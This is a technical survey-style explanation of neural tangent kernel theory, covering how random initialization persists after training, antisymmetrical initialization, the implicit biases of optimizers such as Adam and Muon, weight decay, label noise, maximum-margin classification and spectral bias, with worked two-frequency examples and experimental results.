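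As the width of a randomly initialized network goes to infinity, its initial output becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) measures how rough this function is for fully connected ReLU networks. Its theorem implies that the function has an infinite kernel norm with probability 1 when the inputs have two or more dimensions. Training changes the output by a function of finite norm, so the trained output also has an infinite norm. The claim that a wide network with a standard random initialization "prefers functions of small kernel norm" is therefore wrong if it refers to the output itself.

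One can also penalize the size of the function explicitly. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective on Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* proposes adding an approximation of the output's kernel norm to the loss, and proves that the resulting networks come arbitrarily close to kernel ridge regression. This penalty measures distance from the zero function, whereas the implicit one measures distance from the network's initial output.

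The rule also has a Bayesian interpretation. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) note that the trained output has the same formula as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with prior mean f₀ and the NTK as its covariance, when the labels are noiseless. The prior mean is the best guess before seeing any data. Training from a standard random initialization thus amounts to guessing a random function and then correcting it as little as the data allow.

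### What training leaves of the initial output

It is possible to say exactly how much of the initial output survives. Let S(Y) be the function that the method reaches from a zero initial output when the targets are Y:

S(Y)(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ Y

This is linear in the targets, so S(Y + Z) = S(Y) + S(Z). Now take any initial output f₀. The change f∞ − f₀ must have the smallest kernel norm among functions that equal Y − f₀(X) at the training inputs. That is the same problem as starting from zero with targets Y − f₀(X), so the change is S(Y − f₀(X)). Splitting it by linearity gives the decomposition that Zhang and colleagues proved:

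f∞ = S(Y) + f₀ − S(f₀(X))

The trained output is the solution reached from zero output, plus the initial output f₀, minus the same method's fit to the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The last two terms are the part of f₀ that the method doesn't recover from those values. This part is zero at every training input, so it doesn't affect the training loss.

For θ₀ = (0, 1) the three terms are:

- the solution from zero, 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x
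- the initial output, 0.5 cos 3x
- the fit to the initial output, whose value at the training input is 0.5. This fit is half of the solution from zero, 0.4 cos x + 0.1 cos 3x.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.4 cos x + 0.6 cos 3x, as before. The remainder, 0.4 cos 3x − 0.4 cos x, is 0 at x = 0 and −0.6 at x = π/3. If π/3 is added as a second training input, the two examples determine both parameters, and the starting point no longer affects the result. In general, less of the initial output remains when there are more data, and what remains is mostly its high frequencies, for reasons given in the section on why low frequencies are learned first.

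Chen and colleagues showed that, with the squared loss, training from f₀ gives exactly the same error on a target f* as training from zero gives on the target f* − f₀ at any time during training, not only at the end. This follows from the explicit solution in the first section, where the change in the output depends on the targets and the initial output only through Y − f₀(X). The result matters in practice because people often stop training early.

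A nonzero initial output can also be seen as noise in the labels. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) describes a randomly initialized, infinitely wide network as kernel regression with Gaussian noise added to both the training and the test labels. The noise is correlated, so nearby inputs get similar noise. The fit to the training labels can therefore predict some of the noise on the test labels, and only the rest adds to the error.

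### The error from a random start

Suppose now that the labels come from a true function f*, without noise, and that the initial output is random with mean zero at every input. Measure the error by the integral of the squared difference from f*, written ‖·‖². Zhang and colleagues proved that, with E for the average over random starts,

E‖f∞ − f*‖² = ‖S(f*(X)) − f*‖² + E‖f₀ − S(f₀(X))‖²

The first term on the right is the error from a zero start. The second is the average squared size of the remainder, which can't be negative, so a random start never lowers the error on average.

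To prove this, we subtract f* from the decomposition. The error f∞ − f* is then the sum of S(f*(X)) − f*, which does not depend on f₀, and the remainder, which is linear in f₀. Squaring this sum gives the two terms above plus a cross term. The cross term is linear in f₀, which has mean zero, so it averages to zero.

The two-frequency example shows how individual gains can occur despite an average loss. Suppose the start is (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, so that the initial output is ½ cos 3x or −½ cos 3x. The true function is either cos x or cos 3x, both of which give the training example x = 0, y = 1. The table lists the squared error averaged over the interval from −π to π.

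| True function | Start from zero | Start from ½ cos 3x | Start from −½ cos 3x | Average of the two random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| cos 3x | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

In both rows, the random start adds 0.16 to the error on average. But if the true function is cos 3x, starting from ½ cos 3x gives a quarter of the error of starting from zero.

The theorem averages over f₀ with the kernel held fixed, but in a real network the same random parameters determine both. The calculation still applies at infinite width because the kernel takes a fixed value that, as Luo and colleagues note, depends only on the distribution of the initial parameters. The initial output stays random and does not shrink as the network gets wider. At finite width m, the kernel deviates from its limit by about 1/√m, and this deviation is not independent of f₀. For example,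 unusually large output weights tend to increase both the kernel and the magnitude of f₀.

The proof still holds without independence if f₀ averages to zero among all starts that share the same kernel, and a symmetry guarantees this for most standard networks. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, and the output weights have a distribution symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of all output weights (and of the output bias, if there is one) turns f₀ into −f₀. The derivatives with respect to the output weights stay the same and all other derivatives change sign, so the products that make up the kernel do not change. For every kernel, f₀ and −f₀ are therefore equally likely, and the cross term vanishes at any width. The error from a zero start must then also be averaged over the random kernels. The assumption that the network stays in the linear regime matters more.

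A start that comes from earlier learning has no such symmetry, and it can lower the error. By the result of Chen and colleagues, starting from f₀ helps whenever f* − f₀ is easier for the method to learn than f* itself, as in the second row of the table. Zhang and colleagues mention meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks, as a possible source of such an initial output. Without one, they recommend starting from zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues turn the starting function into a free choice. They train the shifted network

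f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + m(x)

whose initial output is the chosen function m. The added terms do not depend on θ, so the kernel is the same as before. The benefit depends entirely on how good a guess m is.

### How large the added error can be

Chen and colleagues also worked out how quickly the error of an infinitely wide ReLU network falls as the number of noisily labeled examples, n, grows. With a standard random initialization and d-dimensional inputs, the error at the best stopping time falls roughly as n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the true function f* is. They proved the matching lower bound for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. A smoother f* doesn't improve the rate because the initial output f₀ is rough, which makes f* − f₀ rough too.

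For d = 10 the exponent is 3/13, so halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples. With a zero start and a true function of finite kernel norm, their bound has the exponent (d + 1)/(2d + 1), which is 11/21 for d = 10, so halving the bound takes fewer than four times as many. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the exponent for the random start is then close to zero, so extra data would hardly reduce the error.

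Real networks with standard random starts do learn from images. Chen, Li and Lin conclude that a zero start is better and that NTK theory may not fully explain why neural networks perform so well. The second conclusion seems more important, because if the linear regime described practical networks accurately, their usual initialization would be a serious handicap, and there is little sign of that.

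### Antisymmetrical initialization

Starting with very small weights brings the initial output close to zero, but it also shrinks the kernel, because in a network with a hidden layer the derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to other weights. Training then starts slowly, and the parameters have to move far relative to their initial size, which takes the network out of the linear regime. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) sets only the output weights to zero. The derivatives with respect to the first-layer weights are then zero at the start, so only the output weights contribute to the initial kernel.

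Zhang and colleagues proposed antisymmetrical initialization, which removes the initial output and leaves the kernel exactly as it was. It has four steps:

1. Initialize a network f(x, θ) in any usual way, at θ₀.
2. Make a copy of the network with its own parameters θ′, and start the copy at θ₀ as well.
3. Take (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′))/√2 as the new output.
4. Train both copies together.

At the start the two copies are identical, so the new output is zero for every input. The derivatives with respect to θ are those of the original network divided by √2, and the derivatives with respect to θ′ are the same with the opposite sign. Each copy therefore contributes half of the original kernel, and the sum is

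½ k(x, x') + ½ k(x, x') = k(x, x')

The opposite signs make the two copies move in opposite directions, so they stop cancelling as soon as training begins.

In the two-frequency example with θ₀ = (0, 1), both copies start at (0, 1). Training takes the first to about (0.57, 1.28) and the second to about (−0.57, 0.72). The difference is (1.13, 0.57), and dividing it by √2 gives (0.8, 0.4), the same result as starting from zero.

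The factor 1/√2 affects only the training speed. Without it, the kernel would double, and training under the squared loss would run twice as fast but reach the same endpoint, because a constant factor in the kernel cancels in k(x, X) K⁻¹. The method's main drawback is that it doubles the number of parameters. Subtracting the fixed function f(x, θ₀) from the output (the shifted network with m = 0) also gives a zero initial output and the same kernel. This trains only one copy, but it requires storing the initial parameters and evaluating the frozen network at every input.

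### Why the doubling trick changes the kernel

The doubling trick, the older method that Chizat and colleagues used for their scaling argument, copies only the neurons of the last hidden layer. Each copy has the same incoming weights as the original and the negative of its output weight, so the pair contributes a z(x) − a z(x) = 0 to the initial output, where z(x) is the original neuron's activation and a is its output weight.

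The two neurons of a pair also share all earlier layers, so changing a weight in one of those layers changes both activations by the same amount and leaves the output at zero. The derivative of the output with respect to every earlier weight is therefore zero at the start. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the contributions of the output weights and of the last hidden layer's incoming weights double, while those of all earlier layers vanish.

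A network with a single hidden layer has no earlier weights, so the kernel only doubles and the trained function is the same as with antisymmetrical initialization. With two or more hidden layers, the relative sizes of the kernel's terms change, and the trained function generally changes too.

Both kinds of zero start have become common in theoretical work. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) calls antisymmetric initialization popular and uses it for a network with one hidden layer, where the choice between the two kinds makes no difference. Zhou and colleagues study deep ReLU networks and prove that gradient descent can match the best possible error rates of kernel methods. Their symmetric initialization pairs up only the neurons of the last hidden layer and shares the layers below, so the kernel in their theorem has a single term, from the last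 hidden layer's weights (they keep the output weights fixed). To first order, the earlier layers are fixed random features, so the result shows little about what training them adds.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the decomposition and the new initialization in 2019. They first trained a ReLU network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons each on ten points from sin 4x between −1 and 1. The original network passed through the points but fluctuated between them. With either antisymmetrical initialization or the doubling trick, the fitted curve was much flatter. They also trained other very wide networks to obtain the terms of the decomposition, and the sum of these terms accurately predicted the original network's output at 500 test points.

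The training loss fell much faster with antisymmetrical initialization than with the doubling trick or no trick at all. A network of doubled size with an ordinary random start also trained slowly, so size alone does not explain the difference. In the linear regime, the kernel is the same with and without antisymmetrical initialization, so each error pattern decays at the same rate. The advantage must therefore come from a smaller initial error, especially in the patterns that decay slowly.

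The experiment exaggerates the effect because its initial weights were ten times as large as those given by a common initialization rule. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights, this makes the initial output about a thousand times as large. The experiment is a good test of the formula, but it does not show how much a typical random initialization harms the result.

Their second test used the Boston house price data, with 13 properties per case, 400 training cases and 106 test cases. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, and its initial weights were again large, five times the usual scale. The decomposition closely predicted the original network's output on the test cases. The network with antisymmetrical initialization gave clearly different outputs, trained faster and had a much smaller test error.

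In the third test, which was outside the linear regime, a network with four hidden layers of 400 neurons learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. It was trained with the cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, neither of which the theorems cover. With antisymmetrical initialization, training and test accuracy both exceeded 90% after one pass through the data, and training was again faster than without it. The theory does not predict this result, but the result suggests that an unwanted initial output can also hinder networks whose kernel changes.

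*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* calls the same construction the "difference trick". In one of its experiments, a network with 10,000 hidden neurons had lower test error when its initial output was smaller.

A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They subtracted the initial output from several networks, which they call centering, and trained them on the CIFAR-10 images. They trained both ordinary and linearized networks, using the squared loss and small learning rates. The convolutional networks either flattened the last layer's image grid into a vector or averaged over it (pooling). In the standard scaling, the factor 1/√(width) is part of the initial weights, and in the NTK scaling, it is a separate multiplier on the weights. The table gives test accuracy in percent,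 without and with centering.

| Network | Scaling | Ordinary network | Linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Standard | 48 → 53 | 43 → 51 |
| Fully connected | NTK | 46 → 52 | 49 → 52 |
| Convolutional, flattened | Standard | 57 → 61 | 52 → 61 |
| Convolutional, flattened | NTK | 61 → 58 | 56 → 59 |
| Convolutional, pooled | Standard | 80 → 81 | (did not train well) |
| Convolutional, pooled | NTK | 81 → 82 | (did not train well) |

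Centering helped in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was an ordinary network whose linearized version did improve, which fits a theorem that holds only in the linear regime. The comparison is not exact, because the theorem is about squared error and the table shows accuracy. The pooled networks gained only about one point. Lee and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the corresponding infinite-width kernel, where the variance left after seeing more data is small compared with the variance before.

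The same paper shows that centering does not remove all the randomness from initialization. Averaging the outputs of 64 linearized, fully connected networks with different random initializations gave about 58% accuracy, compared with 51% for a single centered network in the standard scaling. The infinite-width kernel also reached 58%. A centered linearized network's trained function still depends on its initialization through the kernel, which varies at finite width. Averaging over many initializations reduces the variation from both the initial output and the kernel, which probably explains most of the seven-point gap.

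## Optimizers and losses that change the rule

The nearest-solution rule assumes plain gradient descent, no penalty on the parameters, and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite outputs. People often train with optimizers such as Adam, add weight decay, or use the cross-entropy loss. Some of these changes lead to a different solution even when the model is exactly linear in its parameters.

### Updates that stay in the span

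The proof of the nearest-solution rule showed that gradient descent stays in the span of the training gradients for any step size, whether each step uses all examples or a random subset. The step size affects only convergence. In the two-frequency example with the squared loss, a step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − 5η/4, so training converges if η is below 1.6 and diverges if it is larger.

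When each step uses a random subset of the examples, training can still converge with a small constant step size. This is because the gradient of every example is zero at an interpolating solution, so the choice of subset no longer affects the update there.

Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step to the current one. If the parameters start at rest, the first step is a linear combination of the training gradients, and so is every later one. Gunasekar and colleagues state this for a start at zero, but it holds for any starting point. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) extends the rule to any method that starts at zero and builds each new point linearly from gradients and earlier points. For any other starting point, the weights on the earlier points must also add up to 1. Otherwise the method rescales the part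 of θ₀ that the training examples do not affect, as weight decay does.

### Preconditioning and sign descent

A preconditioned method multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step, usually to speed up slow directions. If P is fixed and positive definite, each step is a combination of the vectors P∇f(xᵢ, θ₀), and the endpoint is the interpolating solution that minimizes

(θ − θ₀)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ₀)

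This is still a nearest-solution rule, but with a different distance. Suppose P quadruples the speed of θ₂ in the two-frequency example. Starting from zero, the parameters move along (1, 2) and end at (0.5, 1), which gives the function 0.5 cos x + 0.5 cos 3x. Plain gradient descent reached the same function when the second feature was cos 3x instead of ½ cos 3x, so a fixed preconditioner has the same effect as a change of features.

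Gunasekar and colleagues proved a more general version for mirror descent, which takes its gradient steps in the transformed parameters ∇ψ(θ), where ψ is a convex function the user chooses. Mirror descent ends at the interpolating solution closest to the starting point, as measured by the Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from ψ. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) examines which ψ gives the smallest error on new data. If the preconditioner changes with the parameters, as in natural gradient descent, the endpoint can depend on the step size.

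Sign descent uses only the sign of each partial derivative, so all parameters with a nonzero derivative move at the same speed. In the two-frequency example, starting from zero, θ₁ and θ₂ therefore grow equally. When both equal s, the output at x = 0 is 3s/2, which reaches the target at s = 2/3. With steps that shrink to zero, sign descent ends at

θ = (2/3, 2/3)

The squared distance from zero is 8/9, compared with 0.8 for gradient descent. But among interpolating solutions, this one has the smallest maximum absolute parameter value. If neither parameter exceeds s in absolute value, the output at x = 0 is at most 3s/2, so s must be at least 2/3.

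| Update rule | Endpoint from (0, 0) | Trained function from (0, 0) | Endpoint from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Preconditioned, θ₂ four times as fast | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 cos x + 0.5 cos 3x | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Sign descent | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3) cos x + (1/3) cos 3x | (2/3, 2/3) |

With sign descent, the kernel no longer determines the trained function, because rotating the parameter axes leaves the kernel unchanged but can change the signs of the derivatives. If one of the new axes points along (1, ½), only the derivative along that axis is nonzero, and sign descent starting from zero reaches 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x, the same function that gradient descent reaches.

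*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that sign descent from zero on a linear model with one training example always ends at the solution whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, is smallest. This may not hold for several examples. Sign descent is a case of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length in a given norm. Gunasekar and colleagues gave a regression problem with two examples and three parameters in which steepest descent in another norm doesn't reach the solution nearest to its starting point in that norm, even with infinitely small steps.

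### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, separately for each parameter. With one training example, all gradients are multiples of the same vector, so the division removes the differences in size between parameters and leaves only their signs. If Adam converges in the two-frequency example from zero, it therefore also ends at (2/3, 2/3). (This ignores the small stability constant that Adam adds to the denominator.)

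Wilson and colleagues proved a version for several examples. If some multiple of the vector of signs of JᵀY fits the data exactly, Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, converge to it from zero. They used this result to construct a classification problem on which the adaptive methods fail. The labels are 1 or −1. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and every other feature appears in only one training example. If most training examples are positive, the adaptive methods give the first three features the same positive weight τ. The output for a new example with label y is then τ(y + 2), which is positive for both labels, so these methods classify every new example as positive, while gradient descent classifies them all correctly.

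The construction proves that the difference can be large, but it does not show that gradient descent is better in general, because equal weights suit some targets. For example, if the true function is (2/3) cos x + (1/3) cos 3x, sign descent recovers it from the single example at x = 0 and gradient descent does not.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 and keeps its singular vectors. Qu and colleagues proved that Muon without momentum, training a linear map from zero on one example (x, y), ends at the solution with the smallest spectral norm (a matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value). That solution, yxᵀ/‖x‖², also has the smallest Euclidean norm, so gradient descent ends there too.

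The two optimizers can still differ in other linear models. If θ₁ and θ₂ in the two-frequency example are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 weight matrix, the gradient matrix is proportional to diag(1, ½). Muon turns it into the identity matrix, so training from zero ends at (2/3, 2/3). If θ₁ and θ₂ form a single row instead, the gradient has only one nonzero singular value, and Muon ends at (0.8, 0.4). The solution therefore depends on how the model groups its parameters into matrices, even though the kernel is the same for both groupings.

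Qu and colleagues also trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon. Each model did better on a second data set when training continued with its original optimizer. The researchers attribute this to the optimizers' different implicit biases, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the optimizers as the cause.

### Weight decay

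Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For gradient descent this amounts to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which pulls the parameters toward the origin, not toward θ₀.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out the effect of weight decay for models linear in their parameters. The parameter vector θ is the sum of a part in the span of the training gradients and a part perpendicular to it. The training loss acts only on the part in the span, so under gradient flow weight decay shrinks the perpendicular part as e^(−λt). The endpoint therefore lies in the span and no longer depends on the initialization θ₀. As λ goes to zero, this endpoint approaches the interpolating solution nearest to the origin.

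In the two-frequency example with λ = 0.01 and a start at (1, 1), the parameters come close to (0.6, 0.8) within a few units of time, where gradient flow without weight decay would end. But weight decay halves θ₁ − 2θ₂, which would otherwise stay at −1, every 69 units, so the parameters drift almost exactly along the line of solutions to about (0.79, 0.40). The output at the training point hardly changes during the drift, while the output at x = π/3 rises from about −0.1 to 0.2.

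Kim proposes this drift as a mechanism for grokking, in which a network's predictions on new data improve long after it has fit the training data. For gradient descent with learning rate η and momentum β, the drift takes a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Some optimizers apply the decay directly to the parameters rather than through the momentum, which removes the factor 1 − β and makes the drift take ten times as long when β = 0.9. In an experiment on modular addition, the delay closely followed Kim's scaling.

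Weight decay eventually removes any part of the initial output that would otherwise remain after training. This helps on average if the initial output is random, but it can hurt if that output comes from useful earlier training. A penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖ preserves the initial output instead. *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training* (2023) shows that in the infinite-width limit this penalty adds the term −λ(f(x, t) − f(x, 0)) to the output's rate of change, which pulls the output toward its initial value at every input.

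Ordinary weight decay is harder to analyze in a real network because shrinking the weights also shrinks the kernel. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) found that the kernel of an infinitely wide network decays exponentially. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) notes that both the kernel and the output eventually go to zero in the NTK scaling with activations such as ReLU. The kernel changes substantially over a time of order 1/λ, which is also how long Kim's drift takes. The exact result applies to models with fixed features, but a wide network would probably leave the linear regime before the drift finished.

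### Label noise

Another way to change training is to add fresh random noise to the labels at every step of stochastic gradient descent. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied this under the squared loss. They showed that an interpolating solution attracts the noisy training process only if it is a local minimizer, among interpolating solutions, of

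R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ, θ)‖²

In a nonlinear network, R can differ between interpolating solutions. After the network has fit the data, the noise slowly moves it toward solutions where the outputs are less sensitive to the parameters. In a linearized network, the gradients are constant, so R is the same everywhere (5/4 in the two-frequency example) and doesn't favour any solution.

This also follows from the updates, because label noise changes how far a step moves along a training gradient but not the gradient itself. Starting from (1, 1), θ₁ − 2θ₂ stays at −1 however noisy the labels are. The parameters fluctuate around (0.6, 0.8) along the direction (1, ½) and can settle at that point if the step size shrinks suitably.

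Blanc and colleagues confirmed that label noise has no such effect on a ReLU network with a single layer of trainable weights, which is linear in those weights. When they trained two layers on 12 data points without noise, the network fit irregular curves that varied with the random start, but adding label noise made the curves simple. The theory predicts that these simple curves change between convex and concave no more often than the data require. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharp minima.

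Label noise can move a network out of the linear regime. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) proves this for a model whose coefficients are differences of squared parameters, where label noise moves training toward solutions with a small weighted sum of absolute coefficients. If only κ of the d true coefficients are nonzero, training with label noise needs on the order of κ log d examples, while gradient descent in the kernel regime needs a number proportional to d. So although label noise has no effect in the exactly linear model, it can change the solution when there is a small nonlinearity and training runs long enough.

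### Classification losses and the maximum margin

Classification with two labels, 1 and −1, commonly uses the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. It behaves like the simpler exponential loss, Σᵢ e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)), when the outputs are large. When some parameter setting classifies every example correctly, neither loss has a minimum at finite outputs, so the parameters grow without bound.

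The direction θ/‖θ‖ can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved for linear predictors that it tends to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) states the result for linear models with arbitrary features of the input. For a linearized network, the limiting function is proportional to the solution h of

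minimize ‖h‖ₖ subject to yᵢ h(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The margin of a classifier is its smallest value of yᵢh(xᵢ), and the solution h has the largest margin relative to its kernel norm. Its outputs only have to satisfy yᵢh(xᵢ) ≥ 1, whereas in regression they must equal the labels.

The shape of the loss explains this rule. In the gradient of the exponential loss, example i has weight e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ)), so as the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest values of yᵢf(xᵢ) dominate the gradient. The parameters then grow along a positive combination of those examples' gradients, as the optimality condition for the maximum margin requires.

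For example, suppose the two-frequency model is trained on the inputs 0 and π/6, both with label 1. Under the squared loss, the output must be exactly 1 at each input, so the trained function is about 1.155 cos x − 0.155 cos 3x. Under the exponential loss, the function becomes proportional to cos x in the limit, because the smallest-norm function that is at least 1 at both inputs is 1.155 cos x. This function equals 1 at π/6 and exceeds 1 at 0, so the example at 0 has no influence on the limit.

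The starting point also has no influence on the limiting direction, because θ₀ stays fixed while the rest of the parameter vector grows. But its influence fades extremely slowly, as Soudry and colleagues stress. With only the example at x = 0 and a start at (1, 1), θ₁ − 2θ₂ stays at −1 and the output at 0 grows roughly as log t. For the part of the starting point that training leaves unchanged to fall to 1% of the rest of the parameter vector, the output must reach 50, which takes about 4 × 10²¹ units of time. The squared loss removes 99% of its error in fewer than 4 units.

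The nearest-solution rule holds again under label smoothing, which gives every class a positive target probability, as Plenk and colleagues require. If the target probability of the correct class is 0.9 instead of 1, the cross-entropy loss is smallest at an output of log 9, about 2.2, and the linearized network ends at the nearest solution for that target output.

Other optimizers follow a simpler rule in classification than in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, under the exponential loss and with small enough steps, steepest descent in any norm maximizes the margin relative to that norm, from any initialization. Sign descent is steepest descent in the maximum norm, so it maximizes the margin relative to the largest absolute weight.

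Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, summarize results for linear models in which full-batch Adam has the same limit as sign descent, while Muon maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm. They extend these results to certain nonlinear networks, assuming that the direction of the parameters converges. The results for Adam omit its stability constant. With the constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become much smaller than the constant. Gronich and Vardi argue that the constant is usually negligible in practice, so the limit with the constant may be less relevant to actual training. Processing the examples in small batches in a fixed order can also change Adam's limit.

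### How long the kernel margin lasts

An exactly linear model follows the maximum-margin rule in the kernel norm however long it trains, but a real network eventually leaves the linear regime because its parameters keep growing. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that the order of two limits therefore matters. If the initial scale of the weights goes to infinity before the training time does, the classifier approaches the maximum margin in the kernel norm. If training runs forever at each fixed scale, the limit is determined by a different margin problem, which depends on the architecture. Under the squared loss, the order does not matter.

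They located the transition in networks with D layers whose coefficients are differences of Dth powers of the trained weights. If all weights start at α, the kernel description fails once the loss falls to about e^(−cα^D), for some constant c. Heuristically, changing the weights by about α changes the outputs by order α^D, and outputs of that size give a loss of about this size under the exponential loss. With α = 10, D = 2 and c = 1, this loss is about 10⁻⁴³, which no realistic training run would reach. At moderate α and realistic losses, however, their simulations produced classifiers that matched neither limit.

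### Training the output layer or both layers

In one of the two ways of training that Chizat and Bach (2020) compared in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, gradient descent trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer, and the hidden weights stay at their random initial values. The model is then linear in its trained parameters, however long training lasts. They proved that under the exponential loss, with suitable step sizes that need not shrink to zero, the best margin reached after t steps comes within order 1/√t of the maximum. As the width grows, this maximum approaches the maximum margin in the norm of a kernel that contains only the output weights' contribution to the NTK.

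If gradient flow trains both layers of an infinitely wide network with the prefactor 1/m, the hidden neurons move substantially and the kernel result no longer applies. Chizat and Bach proved that the limiting classifier then maximizes the margin relative to the variation norm, which is the smallest total absolute weight on neurons that can produce a given function. A kernel norm depends on the sum of squared weights instead, so it is larger when the same total weight is concentrated on a few neurons. The variation norm does not increase in this way, so it allows solutions that use few distinct neurons.

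The theorem for training both layers requires a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU, and initial neurons that point in all directions. It also assumes that the normalized distribution of neurons converges during training, which Chizat and Bach did not prove, and it gives no convergence rate. For the ordinary ReLU, they needed a further assumption that they call "arguably too strong".

Their experiments used ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. On two-dimensional data, training only the output layer gave smooth boundaries between the classes, and training both layers gave boundaries made of straight pieces. In 15 dimensions, training both layers also gave lower test error. In another run, they trained both layers from very large initial weights with a small step size. The classifier first approached the maximum margin for the NTK, then moved away from it and toward the one for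 the variation norm.

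## Why low frequencies are learned first

Neural networks often fit the broad shape of a target before its fine detail. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) named this tendency spectral bias, and Xu and colleagues, who observed it independently, called it the frequency principle. Spectral bias concerns the order in which training fits the components of a target, while the preference for a small kernel norm concerns the function that training ends at. Either can hold without the other, though people often merge the two claims.

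When the two-frequency model starts at zero and is trained on one example at x = 0, it learns a function that is mostly the slow wave, but it does not learn the slow wave first. The two coefficients grow in a fixed ratio, so both are always the same fraction of the way to their final values.

Now suppose the training inputs cover the circle evenly and the target is cos x + cos 3x. Only one function in the model fits these data, so the kernel norm does not affect which function training reaches. Training still learns cos x first, because its coefficient converges four times as fast as that of cos 3x.

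### A rate for each component

To derive these speeds, take so many evenly spread inputs that an average over examples becomes an integral, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Write e(x, t) for the error f(x, t) − f*(x), where f* is the target. The substitution that gave the output's rate of change in the first section now gives

∂e(x, t)/∂t = −(1/2π) ∫ k(x, x') e(x', t) dx'

The right-hand side averages the error against the kernel, and this averaging only rescales the kernel's eigenfunctions. If the error is a sum of terms eⱼ(t) φⱼ(x), each term therefore has its own equation:

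deⱼ/dt = −λⱼ eⱼ, so eⱼ(t) = e^(−λⱼt) eⱼ(0)

The eigenvalue λⱼ determines how fast the jth component of the error decays. In gradient descent with step size η, each step multiplies that component by 1 − ηλⱼ.

The two-frequency kernel has eigenvalues π for cos x and π/4 for cos 3x when the integral is not averaged. Averaging divides them by 2π, so the error decays at rate λ = 1/2 for cos x and λ = 1/8 for cos 3x. Reducing an error to 1% of its initial size takes ln(100)/λ units of time, which is about 9.2 for cos x and 36.8 for cos 3x.

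These times refer to relative errors. If the target is 100 cos x + cos 3x, the slow wave's error takes 10.6 units of time to fall below 0.5, while the fast wave's error takes 5.5 because it starts out smaller.

A finite data set gives the same rates only if the components are distinguishable at its inputs. Five equally spaced inputs on the circle are enough for the two-frequency model. With four, at 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, cos x and cos 3x have the same value at every input, so they share a single error pattern with rate 5/8. Training on the target cos x then again produces 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x.

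A real network's kernel also moves during training. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out how much this matters for each component. Let Δ be the largest deviation of the network's kernel matrix from the fixed one, with both matrices divided by the number of examples. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error is e^(−λt) times its initial value plus a correction of at most

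(Δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

times the size of the whole initial error. The predicted decay is therefore accurate for components whose λ is much larger than Δ. A moderate change in the kernel can spoil the prediction for the slow components while leaving it nearly exact for the fast ones.

Bowman and Montúfar also proved that the error of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation falls at about these rates on new inputs as well as on the training inputs. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks and other architectures.

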